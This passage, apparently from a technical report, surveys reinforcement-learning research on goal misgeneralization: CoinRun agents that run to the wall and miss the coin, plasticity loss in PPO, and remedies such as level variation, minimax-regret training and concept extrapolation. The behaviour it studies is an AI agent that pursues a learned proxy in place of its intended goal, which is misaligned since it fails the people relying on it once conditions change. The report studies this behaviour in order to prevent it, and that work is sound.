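The integral averages the critic's sensitivity as the activity rises from zero to its actual value, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The results add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole prediction except the fixed baseline $F(0)$. The researchers then compressed the layer's many channels into a few groups, several of which corresponded to recognisable objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

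This made some of the critic's mistakes easy to explain. Its prediction once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the critic misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time, the prediction fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw.

This method can't show which of two redundant features an agent follows. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the prediction should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions would make the same predictions in training but produce different maps. Finding out which feature the agent follows requires a level that separates the coin from the wall, as in the moved-coin tests.

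### Editing the network

The same researchers tested their reading of the hidden layer by removing parts of it. Each object corresponded to a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it received only $Pa$ instead of the activity $a$, with

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This deletes only the part of the activity that lies along $v$. They made one version of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed because of each hazard.

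| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The damage was limited to the chosen hazard, apart from some extra failures with enemies moving right, which can turn round. This is stronger evidence than a map because it shows that the agent's behaviour depends on that direction in its activations. The test applies the logic of *Amnesic Probing* to a game-playing agent.

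The bottom row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the agent failed at them in 32% of levels, compared with 13% after the edit. Repeating the edit reached only about half of full blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network has other ways to detect a buzzsaw. For the same reason, an agent may still use a feature even if removing one direction has no effect on its behaviour. Researchers also need a direction to remove, so they can't use an edit to test for a feature they haven't found in the network.

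The researchers could find recognisable objects only when the agent had trained on many levels. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that a network's features at a given level of detail, such as whole objects, tend to be recognisable to people if and only if training varies enough at that level. This would explain why the readable features were whole objects and not smaller visual details, since CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns.

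To test it, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated whether each agent's features were interpretable. Averaged over agents and raters, about 20% of features were interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. With 100 training levels, the critic's prediction rose smoothly through each level, as it did for Raileanu and Fergus's agents trained on 200 levels. These agents' features focused on irrelevant background objects.

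The ratings were subjective, and at 100 training levels they ranged from 4% to 53%. The raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. Even if it is right, diverse levels make a feature interpretable only if the feature varies across them. Adding more levels with the coin always beside the end wall would not make it easier to tell whether the network had learned to detect the coin or the wall.

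## Whether an agent can relearn ignored features after a change

The robot slides on the first day after the yellow tiles become slippery, which is a zero-shot failure. If training continues, the slides enter its batches of experience. Reward in those batches now depends on tile colour, so going straight over a yellow tile has a lower advantage than going round it.

The robot may still learn slowly. Suppose its policy goes straight over the next tile with probability $p = \sigma(u + wz)$, where $z$ is +1 on yellow and −1 on grey, and training has left $w$ at 0. Going straight is now worse than going round by 1 point on yellow and better by 0.1 on grey. If the colours are equally common, the gradient on the colour weight is

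$$g_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(0.1) = -0.55\,p(1-p)$$

The gradient is −0.14 for an undecided policy with $p = 0.5$ and −0.005 for a well-trained one with $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller. Adam rescales small gradients, so the real slowdown is probably less severe. But the trained robot also goes around only one tile in a hundred, so it gets little experience of the better action. It learns slowly because its policy strongly favors the old action, not because its network is damaged.

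The calculation also assumes that $z$ reaches the later layers. If the encoder gives yellow and grey tiles the same vector, the encoder has to change before the robot can treat them differently, and some networks become less able to learn as they are trained.

### Rank, capacity and plasticity

*Feature rank* measures how many directions a representation makes substantial use of. Researchers record the vectors for $N$ observations in a matrix with one row per observation and one column for each of the $D$ units in the last hidden layer. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the vectors extend along perpendicular directions. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, take the feature rank to be the smallest $k$ for which

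$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99$$

Suppose the robot's representation has two units. One is +3 when the bay is on the left and −3 when it is on the right. The other is +0.2 on yellow tiles and −0.2 on grey ones. Over the four combinations of bay position and tile colour, the squared singular values are $4 \times 9 = 36$ and $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$. The bay's direction accounts for 99.6% of their sum, so the feature rank is 1. If the colour unit were ±0.5 instead, the bay's share would fall to 97.3% and the rank would be 2.

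A probe could read floor colour perfectly from a representation whether its rank is low or high. A low rank means that a few directions dominate the representation, but a weakly encoded feature can still be present outside them. A high rank does not guarantee that the network encodes floor colour.

*Capacity loss*, a term from Lyle's thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), is the decline in a network's ability to fit new targets. To measure it, Moalla and colleagues save copies of the agent during training, then train each copy for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error is the capacity loss. Because the targets are unrelated to the agent's task, the test measures how well the network can learn in general.

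*Plasticity* is the broader ability to adapt to new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define its loss by comparison with a fresh network:

$$\text{plasticity loss} = c(\text{old network, trained on the new task}) - c(\text{fresh network, trained on the new task})$$

Here $c$ is the error on the new task, and both networks get the same optimiser and training budget. The comparison is fair when both networks learn from the same data. Reinforcement learning agents collect their own data, so a previously trained agent can fall behind a new one just because it keeps visiting the wrong states. Lehnert and colleagues gave this explanation for why a DQN agent that had learned one lock was slower on a changed lock than an agent starting from random weights.

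Loss of plasticity is different from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning damages old abilities. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from a third problem, which is that an agent may not learn reusable structure until reward makes it valuable. The robot's failure to learn floor colour is an example of this third problem. It becomes a plasticity problem only if the network also struggles to learn the colour once reward depends on it.

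### PPO networks that stop telling states apart

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with five seeds per setting. They gave the actor and critic separate networks and ran each MuJoCo task with two activation functions. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of MuJoCo task and activation function. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks.

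The environments stayed the same throughout, but the data changed because an improving policy visits new states and its advantages change. To strengthen this effect, the researchers increased the number of passes over each batch. With more passes, the values entering the last hidden layer's activation function grew faster, the rank fell sooner and performance collapsed earlier. Fewer passes only postponed the collapse, which appeared at every setting once training ran long enough.

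After a full collapse on Atari, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer was *dead*, meaning that it output zero for every observation in the batch. The action probabilities then depended only on constants in the output layer, so they were the same in every state, and they were close to uniform. The agent therefore ignored everything on the screen, including objects that had affected its reward from the start. In the shooting game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so the critic did not cause the collapse.

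The agents did not recover. Around the collapse, each round of updates improved PPO's objective by less and less, while the capacity loss rose sharply. Dead units in these Atari networks also pass no gradient back, so ordinary training can't easily revive them.

### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

PPO's clipped objective should prevent sudden damage to the policy, but it clips each decision separately. After an action's probability in one state has passed the clipping limit, updates for other states can keep changing it. These side effects are small if the network represents the states with very different vectors.

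Moalla and colleagues analysed the opposite case, with two states and a representation that has only one live unit. In a numerical example, the unit equals 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\sigma(d)$ in $x$ and $\sigma(2d)$ in $y$. Both probabilities start at 0.50, and $a$ has a positive advantage in both states. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each probability should stop near 0.60. State $y$ reaches 0.60 first, when $x$ is at 0.55. The updates for $x$ then keep raising $d$ until $x$ also reaches 0.60, which raises $y$ to 0.69. If the unit were 5 in state $y$, its probability would reach 0.88.

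When the unit has opposite signs in the two states, the updates conflict. If its value is −0.5 in state $y$, raising the probability of $a$ in state $x$ to 0.60 lowers it to 0.45 in $y$, even though $a$ is also the better action in $y$.

The measurements from Phoenix fit this account. Among agents with high rank, the researchers found no significant relation between representation quality and how far probabilities overshot the limit, but the overshoot grew as the representation became very poor. They argue that poor representations weaken clipping and that the resulting large updates damage the representation further. The toy case proves that a poor representation can weaken clipping, while the evidence for the whole loop in real agents is that the two problems appear together.

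Similar vectors would also make relearning harder for the robot. If the yellow and grey tiles have nearly the same vector, an update that discourages driving over yellow also discourages driving over grey, and the next update that encourages driving over grey undoes the first. This extends the argument to a case that Moalla and colleagues did not test.

### New levels and shuffled images

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment itself. In their main task, a PPO agent moves through a small maze and earns 1 point for each blue jewel and −1 for each red one. Training runs for ten rounds with 100 levels each, and one of three changes happens between rounds:

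- *Permute* shuffles the positions of the image's patches, in the same way for every level in the round.
- *Window* replaces the 100 levels with 100 new ones from the same generator.
- *Expand* adds 100 new levels and keeps the old ones.

Juliani and Ash compared an agent that kept its weights from round to round (*warm-started*) with one that got new random weights each round. Under permutation, the warm-started agent did worse on both the training levels (p = 0.04) and new levels (p = 0.02). They also describe a decline under the window change and poorer generalisation under expansion. However, with five runs per method, the differences between the two agents on the maze were not statistically significant for either of these changes (p-values from 0.25 to 0.47). In CoinRun, they report a gap between the agents under all three changes.

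Across the remedies tested, agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to lose more performance. In a model fitted to several measurements at once, weight size predicted the decline on training levels, and the number of dead units predicted it on new levels. These are correlations, so they don't show that large weights caused the decline.

Of the three changes, permutation is the most similar to the robot's problem, because the network has to learn to detect jewels from inputs that used to represent something else. But the jewels affected reward in every round, and none of the changes makes a visible but previously irrelevant feature affect reward. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how an agent recovers an ignored feature.

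### Reusing features that are nearly good enough

A network can also learn a new task well on its training data and still generalise worse because of its training on the old one. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, which let them control exactly how the data changed. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 passes, then trained on the correct, complete set for another 1,500.

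| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on every pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed and gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the set, gradually completed | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The researchers propose that networks reuse the features they already have when these are good enough for the new data, even if other features would generalise better. They call the reused features *legacy features*. To test this, they split training into two phases and measured how useful the representation from the first phase was for the final task. When a simple classifier on top of that representation reached only about 30% accuracy, the network's final performance hardly suffered, apparently because the network replaced those features. When the classifier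 reached around 60%, final performance dropped markedly.

That result is also evidence against dead units as the main cause, because the networks whose first phase was least useful learned well afterwards. The damaged networks relied on more directions in their representation, so feature rank would not have predicted this problem.

Suppose most of the slippery yellow tiles in the warehouse lie beside shelves, which the robot already detects. It might learn to keep away from shelves and never learn to detect yellow. It would do well until a slippery yellow tile appeared in the middle of the floor. Of the mechanisms here, this is the closest to a case where an agent keeps ignoring a feature after it starts to matter. The direct evidence for it comes from image classifiers, so applying it to a PPO agent is an inference.

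### Plateaus with other causes

An agent can stop improving without losing plasticity. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on 512 simulated robot bodies and found that its performance levelled off early when each training round changed the policy too much relative to the noise in its data. The policy then jumped around a good solution without settling on it.

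They controlled the size of these changes by keeping the policy close to an average of its own recent versions. When they strengthened this restraint on an agent whose performance had levelled off, it resumed learning at once and eventually did as well as an agent trained with the stronger restraint, so its network had still been able to learn. Weakening the restraint returned performance to the plateau.

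More passes over each batch also made these plateaus more likely when the restraint was weak, so a drop in performance after extra passes isn't enough to tell the two problems apart. Moalla and colleagues have separate evidence for a loss of learning ability because they measured capacity directly.

Beukman and colleagues recommend collecting data from more environments in parallel, which reduces noise and makes each update smaller. In Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, performance under standard settings stalled before ten billion steps. With more than a million parallel environments, it kept improving up to a trillion steps.

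*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links plasticity loss to another factor, the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which PPO agents draw continuous actions. Neither of these factors depends on which features affect reward.

### Comparing the remedies

Juliani and Ash tested most of the common remedies in one setting. The table compares their results in the maze under permutation with those of the agent that got new random weights every round. "Worse" means a statistically significant shortfall, and "similar" means the test found no significant difference, though with five runs it could easily miss a moderate one.

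| Remedy | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| None (warm start) | Worse (p = 0.04) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
| New weights for the final layer only | Worse (p = 0.04) | Worse (p = 0.04) |
| Plasticity injection: freeze the final layer and add a fresh one | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.007) |
| CReLU: pass on both the positive and negative part of each signal | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
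| LayerNorm: rescale the signals within each layer | Similar (p = 0.45) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| L2 penalty on large weights | Similar (p = 0.94) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
| Shrink and perturb: halve the weights and mix in random ones between rounds | Similar (p = 0.93) | Similar (p = 0.39) |
| Regenerative regularisation: pull weights towards their starting values | Similar (p = 0.90) | Similar (p = 0.99) |
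| Soft shrink and perturb, with LayerNorm | Similar (p = 0.84) | Similar (p = 0.82) |

The soft version of shrink and perturb mixes in one millionth of a random weight after every gradient step, so it needs no signal that the environment has changed. Combined with LayerNorm, it was the only method to beat full resets significantly on new levels under the window change (p = 0.047), but with eleven methods tested, that result could be due to chance. The researchers scored each agent by its change since the first round, which may understate LayerNorm's benefit because LayerNorm tends to raise performance from the start.

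Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 remedies and found that general regularisation methods often work better than those designed to preserve plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that changing the optimiser can also help. A PPO agent gradually lost its ability to learn as it cycled 20 times through four simplified Atari games with shuffled input channels. An optimiser called AdamO preserved that ability with each of two activation functions, over eight seeds.

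Moalla and colleagues instead penalised changes to the actor's representation. Their method, *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), adds a penalty on the squared difference between the current inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function and those that the data-collecting policy produced for the same states. It compares values before activation because dead units would block the gradient. They tested it in the environments where collapse had been worst. In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and the capacity loss, and prevented performance from collapsing. The best runs improved only slightly, so the benefit came mostly from preventing collapse.

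Sharing one encoder between the actor and the critic also reduced collapse in those two games, but it made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards. Resetting Adam's running averages for each new batch raised the rank in the Atari games but did not prevent collapse.

### Copying the policy into a fresh network

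Igl and colleagues found that a fresh network trained only to copy a damaged classifier's answers on its training images reached the same test accuracy as a network whose data had never changed. Their method for reinforcement learning, *Iterated Relearning* (ITER), applies the same idea. At intervals during PPO training, a new network learns to match the current actor's action probabilities and the critic's values while also training on reward, and then replaces the old network.

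ITER improved average returns on new levels across a set of Procgen games. In Climber, returns on the training levels did not improve, which suggests that the new network learned features that generalised better. All the Procgen agents, with and without ITER, used a penalty on large weights, so ITER gave a benefit beyond what the penalty provided. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related step for agents that first learn from a fixed data set. The policy is copied into a new, partly frozen network before the agent starts to collect its own experience.

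Copying a policy into a new network can't restore a feature that the policy ignores. A new network trained to match the sliding robot's choices would be given the same action probabilities for yellow and grey tiles, so this training would not teach it to use colour. Copying might still help with later learning, because the early layers of a fresh network pass on much of the information in an image, including its colours. ITER's experiments did not test this, since every new level followed the same rules as the training levels.

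### Testing recovery directly

The studies of PPO show that a network can lose its ability to learn even when the rules of its environment stay the same. They do not show that features irrelevant to reward are harder to recover than others. To test that, a researcher would make one visible but irrelevant feature start to affect reward, continue training the old agent, and compare it with one trained from scratch. Control agents would face an equally difficult change in a feature they already used. Several causes could slow the old agent, and each would need a separate test.

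| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The old habit keeps the robot from trying the better action | Train the old and fresh networks on the same recorded data |
| The encoder dropped floor colour | Fit a probe for colour, or retrain only the later layers |
| The network has lost plasticity | Measure its error when it learns unrelated targets |
| The policy changes too much in each round | Strengthen the restraint and see whether learning resumes at once |

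## Varying the training environments

Before an agent fails, designers can train it on levels where the feature it would otherwise ignore affects return. This changes the mix of levels but not the reward function. In CoinRun, this means moving the coin in some training levels so that running to the right-hand wall no longer always leads to reward.

### How much variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared at a random spot during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they report that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and ran on to the end, and that larger percentages reduced this further.

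Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions where the coin could appear, instead of the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. They trained ten agents per setting with V-MPO and tested each for 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere, so they did not need to see every position in training to learn to head for the coin.

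Results were less encouraging in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step, from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents performed better with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese when the region is small, so the agent loses little return. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin can lose the whole reward.

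Longer episodes can also vary an agent's training, without any change to the level generator. The agents that hoarded shields in the grid with monsters had trained on 25-step episodes. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, the agents survived long enough to experience the grid without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200 steps. In the published videos, they switch almost entirely to apples once the monsters are gone.

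### Why rare levels can suffice, and why they can fail

The two-cue policy can show what a small share of unusual levels does to PPO's gradient. It moves right with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ gives the side the coin is on and the layout cue $x_2$ is always 3. Suppose a share $f$ of the training levels has the coin on the left. Let $p$ be the probability of moving right when the coin is on the right, and $q$ the probability of moving right when it is on the left. The gradients of expected reward $J$ are

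$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1} = (1-f)\,p(1-p) + f\,q(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_2} = 3(1-f)\,p(1-p) - 3f\,q(1-q)$$

Both kinds of level increase the coin's weight, but they pull the layout's weight in opposite directions. The pull from the unusual levels is proportional to their share and to $q(1-q)$, which is small when the policy is confident, even if it is wrong.

The policy that trained only on ordinary levels until $p$ was 99% has a $q$ of 97.5%. If 2% of levels now have the coin on the left, the ordinary levels contribute $0.98 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.0097$ to the first gradient and the unusual ones $0.02 \times 0.024 \approx 0.0005$, so $q$ still rises. At this point, $q$ would fall only if more than about a quarter of the levels had the coin on the left. Training also has little chance to correct this mistake, because the policy moves left towards a left-hand coin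 in only about one decision in 2,000.

Including the unusual levels from the first step helps because $q(1-q)$ is then 0.25, about ten times larger. The table shows the highest value $q$ reaches under plain gradient ascent from zero weights before it starts to fall.

| Share of levels with the coin on the left | Highest probability of moving right, away from the coin |
|---|---|
| 2% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 98% |
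| 25% | 78% |
| 45% or more | 50%, the starting value |

In every row, $q$ eventually falls towards zero, because a policy with a large enough coin weight earns full reward on both kinds of level, and the ordinary levels stop changing the policy once it has solved them. But at 2%, reaching the turning point takes thousands of times as many steps as reaching 99% on ordinary levels, so a training run of normal length would end with a policy that ignores the coin.

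The outcome changes if the layout cue is only as strong as the coin. Ordinary levels then strengthen both weights equally, and the two effects cancel when the coin is on the left. Unusual levels lower $q$ from the first step, however rare they are. If 2% of levels are unusual, the policy learns them 49 times more slowly than the ordinary ones, but a long training run can make up for this.

The toy policy with a cue of 3 underestimates how much the CoinRun agents improved at 2%. It leaves out the entropy bonus, which keeps the agent trying the less likely action, and Adam, which enlarges small gradients. The real coin may also be easier to detect, relative to the layout, than in the toy policy.

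### Average return and the worst shortfall

In all these experiments the designer fixed a distribution of levels, and the agent maximised its average return over levels drawn from it. Researchers call this *domain randomisation*, and roboticists use it to prepare policies trained in simulation for the real world. The method is weak when distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy lowers return, are rare, because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses little average return.

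Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead. A policy's regret on a level is its shortfall from the best achievable return, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$.

The *minimax expected regret* objective looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ to make it as large as possible:

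$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The policy that pursues the proxy everywhere does badly by this standard. If its return is more than 0.5 below the optimum on each distinguishing level, the adversary can select one of them every time, so the policy's regret exceeds 0.5 however rare those levels are in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof is short:

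1. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under the adversary's worst distribution.
3. The deployment distribution is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

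Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum. The guarantee also holds when the adversary is imperfect, but the bound worsens in proportion to the adversary's error.

Regret matters here because maximising the worst-case return doesn't work. An adversary that minimises return can pick mazes in which walls cut the agent off from the cheese. Every policy earns zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret won't favour them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to maximise the worst-case return, the agents did not become competent on any kind of level.

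The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose some warehouses hide which of two gates is open, so that any policy must lose at least 0.3 in the worst case there. The objective then gives the agent no reason to reduce a loss of 0.2 in warehouses where the bay has moved, even if the agent can see the bay and could avoid the loss entirely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this difference to their bound and suggest a refined objective that keeps reducing regret where possible.

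### Three grid worlds

In practice, training can only approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations from a family of methods called *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent. Both keep a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train a PPO agent on levels from it.

- *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR$^\perp$) draws new levels from the designer's distribution, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps the worst ones.
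- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not create one from an ordinary level.

Estimating regret requires a value for the best achievable return. One estimator used the highest return the agent had earned on the level. The other, an *oracle*, calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

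The three environments were mazes on a 13×13 grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, which the researchers encoded six times in the observation to make it salient. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

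| Environment | Share at which domain randomisation worked | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share above zero with the oracle, but did worse than domain randomisation without it |

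Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones. Much longer training made domain randomisation only slightly more robust in the dish environment.

The regret-based methods did better largely because, in nearly every case, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than the designer's distribution supplied them, which raises $f$ in the gradient above. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR$^\perp$ with the estimated maximum was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because estimating regret requires playing extra levels.

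The methods fell short of the theorem in several ways. The worst failure was in the keys environment, where ACCEL estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. If an agent always collects every key before it opens the last chest, its best return on a level may be little higher than its usual return. The estimated regret is then close to zero although the true regret is large, and the level drops out of the buffer. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse, because its adversary followed the misleading estimates more closely than PLR$^\perp$ did.

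Performance also fell as distinguishing levels became rarer, although the theorem does not depend on their share. An adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn, and when the designer's distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the main methods failed as domain randomisation did. Tests of 122 cheese positions in one maze also showed single positions where an otherwise robust agent failed.

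The share of varied training levels needed also differs between studies. CoinRun agents improved greatly at 2%, while two of these mazes needed about 10%. This share probably depends on how salient the proxy is and how much return the agent loses by following it, so neither figure is a safe rule for a new environment.

### Uncertainty that the training levels leave behind

Regret-based training still assumes that the right levels are available. In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) instead considers an agent with a limited set of training levels. Many environments match those levels but differ elsewhere, and on a new level the agent does not know which of them it is in. Part of its situation is therefore hidden even if it sees the whole screen.

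Ghosh calls the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state, and *epistemic* means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Each episode takes place in an environment $M$ drawn from the posterior $P(M \mid D)$, the probability of each environment given the training data $D$. The agent must earn as much return as it can without being told which environment it is in. Ghosh reports that a policy generalises as well as possible, on average over that posterior, if and only if it maximises expected return in this problem.

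In an ordinary, fully visible environment, the best policy can always be deterministic and needs no memory. In an epistemic POMDP, the best policy may need randomness or memory. Suppose a robot in a new warehouse has to pick one of two gates, and its training suggests a 70% chance that the left gate is the open one. Each attempt at a closed gate uses up a step and returns the robot to the same spot.

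| Policy | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always try the left gate | Unlimited, since it never succeeds 30% of the time |
| Choose at random each time, left with probability 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Try left first, then right if left was closed | 1.3 |

The third policy needs memory, and it uses the first attempt partly to find out where the agent is. Ghosh draws the same lesson from a game in which an agent guesses an image's label until it is right. A standard training algorithm produces an agent that always repeats its first guess. This works perfectly on familiar images, but when the agent mislabels a new image, it keeps repeating the same wrong guess. The first two rows of the table match what Keshari found in Miner.

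PPO's policies are somewhat random, but the entropy bonus spreads the randomness over all situations instead of concentrating it where the training levels leave the best action uncertain. Ghosh and co-workers designed LEEP, an algorithm that approximates the epistemic POMDP by *bootstrapping*, or resampling the training data to get several plausible datasets. LEEP generalised better than PPO on four Procgen games. Ghosh describes it as a crude approximation because the true posterior cannot be calculated in most interesting problems.

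This argument covers only some of the features in this report. If an agent trains on CoinRun with every coin at the end, its data fit both a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall. An agent that kept both possibilities open would pick up the coin on its way to the wall. The argument does not cover slippery yellow tiles, because the robot drove over thousands of yellow tiles in the old warehouse without sliding. If the rules stay fixed, those data rule out an environment where yellow tiles are slippery. Even a robot following an ideal solution to the epistemic POMDP would drive straight over them, at least until the first slide.

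### Hedging between two rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues tested something close to this kind of hedging on CoinRun. Their method, the *Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation* (ACE), belongs to the company Aligned AI, where several of them worked, so outsiders can't examine how it forms its hypotheses. The results below come from the developers themselves.

The agent first trained with the true reward on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mostly by moving right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

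The developers built a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two candidates. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right candidate, giving a single bit of feedback. This agent then trained on the chosen candidate for 100,000 steps, still without any true reward from the new levels. Each agent played 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved.

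| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The prudent agent scored about six points higher than the standard agent without any new information about reward, and the human choice added another six. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues do not say how many of those misses came from deaths or timeouts.

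ACE did not have to generalise zero-shot, because it saw images from the changed levels before its test. This requires less than domain randomisation, in which a designer who moves coins in training must also supply correct rewards for them. However, the two goals were visibly separate in the new images, whereas images of yellow tiles would not have shown that the tiles had become slippery.

### Somebody has to vary the right thing

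Every method that changes the levels depends on the set of levels it can reach. The minimax theorem applies to any mixture of levels in the designer's space, but not to levels outside it. Agents trained with a variant of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere learned the right goal even when the designer's distribution had no distinguishing levels. This worked because the researchers had written an edit that moved the cheese.

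Varying the feature is not always enough. More random floor colours would not teach the warehouse robot that yellow tiles are slippery if colour has no effect in the simulator. The simulator has to include warehouses where yellow tiles are slippery and give correct rewards in them. If yellow tiles are slippery in only some warehouses, the robot also needs memory, so that it can work out from one slide which kind of warehouse it is in.

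Shah and colleagues argue that a core difficulty with varying the training environments is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training even though no one decided to fix them. Their example is an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same bookings. Its designers could have trained it on simulated pandemics only if they had considered that possibility.

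## Learning features without the reward

Varying the training levels covers only the changes the designers thought of. Designers can also train the network on something besides reward, so that it encodes more of the scene than the task requires. The warehouse robot would still slide on the first day, but if it already encoded floor colour, it might learn faster to avoid the yellow tiles.

### Extra tasks alongside the reward

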